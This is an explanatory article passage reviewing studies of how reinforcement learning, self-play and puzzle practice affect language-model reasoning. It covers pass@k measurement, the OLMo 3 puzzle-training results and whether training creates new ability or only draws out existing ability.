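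The researchers also used another language model to look for the same habits in the player's games and its mathematics solutions. Late in training, the player considered cases one at a time in 72% of games and 71% of mathematics solutions. It calculated the average result of a choice in 78% of games but only 28% of mathematics solutions, where such averages are less often useful. In poker, for instance, it would compare folding, which loses one chip, with the average result of calling, which loses two if the opponent has the better card. These habits are general, but they are also common in mathematics textbooks, so the player may have had them before it played any games.

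A model can also invent its own exercises. *Absolute Zero* (2025) describes a system in which one model both writes programming tasks and solves them. Suppose the program is "add 3, then double". The model may have to

- work out that an input of 4 gives 14 (deduction),
- find the input that gives 20, which is 7 (abduction), or
- write the program after seeing only that 4 gives 14 and 7 gives 20 (induction).

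*Towards Understanding Self-play for LLM Reasoning* (2025) explains that the model earns rewards for both writing good tasks and solving them, and that running the code provides the right answers. The "zero" in the name means that no human-written practice problems are used. The later study started from models that had already learned to program, which is very different from starting with random weights.

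### Thirty-two attempts at each problem

Many of the strongest claims in this field depend on letting a model try each problem several times. If it solves a problem with probability *p* on each independent attempt, the chance that it succeeds at least once in *k* attempts is

pass@*k* = 1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*

| Chance of success on one attempt | At least once in 32 | At least once in 256 |
|---|---|---|
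| 0.1% | 3% | 23% |
| 1% | 28% | 92% |
| 10% | 97% | Almost 100% |

A model that solves a problem 1% of the time will solve it at least once in 32 attempts about 27.5% of the time. This makes the measure useful for finding out what a model can do at all, but much less useful for judging how far to rely on it, because a user without an answer key wouldn't know which of the 32 answers to believe.

*When RL Suppresses Its Own Vocabulary* (Maniparambil, Karuvally and colleagues, 2026) used this measure to study OLMo 3, a 7-billion-parameter model. The model had already learned mathematics from pretraining and instruction training, but the researchers then trained it only on four kinds of puzzle, such as connecting islands with the right number of bridges. At first it solved none of these puzzles, so rewards alone would have taught it almost nothing. The researchers therefore trained it to imitate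 correct solutions from a stronger model, DeepSeek Reasoner, before they used reinforcement learning.

They tested the model on 100 very hard mathematics problems.

| Training so far | Right on a single attempt | Solved at least once in 32 |
|---|---|---|
| No puzzles | 1.5% | 16% |
| Imitation of puzzle solutions | 2.7% | 23% |
| Imitation, then ordinary reinforcement learning | 2.8% | 29% |
| Imitation, then reinforcement learning with a novelty bonus | 3.2% | 36% |

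The rise from 16% to 36% is striking for a model that had practised no mathematics in these stages. But even the best version was wrong on nearly 97% of its individual attempts.

The researchers added the bonus to counter a side effect of ordinary reinforcement learning. After learning by imitation, the model sometimes proposed an idea, found that it failed and tried another. Ordinary reinforcement learning made it carry out longer calculations and check them more, but in mathematics it proposed tentative ideas 70% less often and abandoned them 80% less often. Sticking with the first approach worked well on familiar puzzles, where it was usually right. The bonus added up to 0.2 to the reward for correct solutions that the earlier model would have been unlikely to produce, and the model partly regained its tendency to change approach.

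Whether the bonus improved performance in mathematics is less certain. The versions with and without it solved 20 of the same problems. Only the version with the bonus solved another 16, and only the version without it solved another 9. If the two were equally good, a split at least this uneven would happen by chance about 23% of the time. The proposed explanation is also incomplete, because only 3 of the 24 successful attempts on those 16 problems contained the clearest signs of backing out of an idea.

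Training OLMo to imitate a much stronger system's written reasoning about puzzles produced the most reliable gains. On AIME 2025, an easier mathematics competition, it raised OLMo's single-attempt score from 9.4% to 27%, and ordinary reinforcement learning then added only 2.6 points. The puzzle reasoning therefore helped with mathematics, but the system that wrote it was also good at mathematics. Having OLMo imitate the same system on another subject would help show how much of the benefit came from the puzzles.

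### Losses in programming

Practice in one subject can also make a model worse at another. After the knights-and-knaves training that improved its mathematics, Li and colleagues' base model's score on two programming tests fell from 67.5% to 56.1%. A second set of puzzles left the programming score at 68%, and the two sets together raised it to 71.4%. These results are more mixed than Li and colleagues' conclusion that the benefits of puzzles don't extend to programming. The largest drop came from Countdown, a game in which players combine numbers to reach a target. Training on it reduced the programming score to 29.6%, though it helped with logic puzzles.

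Some of these changes probably have little to do with reasoning. Li and colleagues took an instruction-trained model that had practised knights and knaves puzzles and tested it on MATH500 with two versions of the standard wording around each question. It scored 73.2% with the wording from its training and 1.8% with the other. If the format can make this much difference, some improvements after training may also come from learning the expected format rather than from better reasoning.

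Practice in mathematics doesn't reliably improve other abilities either. *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?* (2025) compares more than 20 publicly available models that are strong at mathematics. The tests covered other reasoning, such as science, programming and planning, and tasks that need little reasoning, such as following instructions. Some models had improved outside mathematics but others hadn't, so a high mathematics score is weak evidence that a model's training improved it in general.

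### Does the training create ability or draw it out?

A model that solves more problems after reinforcement learning may have learned new ways to reason, or it may just be using its existing methods more often. *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025) tried to distinguish the two by giving models up to 1,024 attempts per problem. If training creates new ability, the trained model should solve more problems than the original however many attempts both get.

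Trained models solved more problems than the original models on the first attempt, but the originals solved more when both were given tens or hundreds of attempts. This happened in mathematics, programming and problems with pictures. On one mathematics test, an original model with 32 billion parameters solved about 9 percentage points more of the problems than its trained version after 128 attempts. In another experiment, training raised the single-attempt score from 26.1% to 42.5% but lowered the score with 256 attempts.

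Training can raise a model's average success rate on a single attempt while reducing the number of problems it solves when given many attempts. Suppose a model solves each of two problems 5% of the time. After training, it solves the first 60% of the time but never solves the second. Its average on a single attempt has risen from 5% to 30%, but with 256 attempts at each problem, it now solves one instead of both.

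To check whether the original models had reached some right answers by luck, the researchers read the original model's reasoning on 25 of the hardest school-level problems it had solved, and found at least one valid solution to 24 of them. Results were similar in programming, where it is very hard to pass a full set of tests by guessing. The original model also assigned fairly high probability to the trained model's solutions, which suggests it could plausibly have written them itself. By contrast, a model trained to imitate a stronger one solved many more problems than the original, however many attempts they were given. Yue and colleagues conclude that imitation can teach new ways of reasoning, whereas current reinforcement learning mostly makes existing ones more frequent.

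The reward system may explain this, because a model can't learn from problems it fails on every attempt. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) accepts this explanation but argues that a curriculum can overcome the limitation. If practice on easier problems raised a model's success rate on a hard problem from zero to one in eight, the model could start learning from the hard problem.

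Maniparambil and colleagues also claim that their training took the model beyond what it could already do. Their first stage was imitation, which is consistent with Yue's account. The rise from 23% to 29% under ordinary reinforcement learning is harder to reconcile with it. But they stopped at 32 attempts, and some of Yue's original models needed more than that to catch up, so the model from the imitation stage might also have caught up with more attempts.

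Whether practice transfers may depend on the subject. *Revisiting Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning from A Cross-Domain Perspective* (2025) describes training on 92,000 examples from six domains. It concludes that reinforcement learning can draw out knowledge that models already have in mathematics, programming and science, which are common in pretraining data, but is more likely to develop new reasoning in less familiar domains. This fits well with Yang's results, in which any kind of practice improved mathematics but only practice in logic improved logic.

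Neither process quite matches the hypothesis. A model must learn mathematics before training can draw out that knowledge. Learning to solve knights-and-knaves puzzles may create a new skill, but in Yang's experiment that skill hardly helped with other puzzles. Reinforcement learning can create ability in some settings, as when AlphaZero learned chess from random weights. Yue and colleagues suspect that this is harder for language models because the number of things they could write is so vast.

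### Practising one subject before another

Yang and colleagues also ran an experiment that comes closer to testing whether order matters. They trained a model on one subject and then a second, and compared its final score in the second subject with the score of a model trained only on that subject. The table shows the difference in percentage points.

| Second subject | After mathematics | After science | After logic | After puzzles |
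|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | – | −5.0 | +0.1 | −3.1 |
| Science | +2.5 | – | −0.2 | +0.7 |
| Logic | −0.3 | −7.6 | – | −1.1 |
| Puzzles | −1.7 | +1.7 | +0.1 | – |

The earlier subject helped in five cases and hurt in seven, with an average change of about −1.2 points. Starting with logic, the most abstract of the four subjects, made almost no difference to any of the other three. If practice in logic had made the model a better learner, the model should have done better in whatever subject came next.

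The small differences may be noise, because the score for logic training alone was 97.7% in one experiment and 88.1% in another. The researchers also compared final scores, so training on an earlier subject could have made the model learn faster without changing that score. To check this, they would have to count how many problems each model needed to reach the same score.
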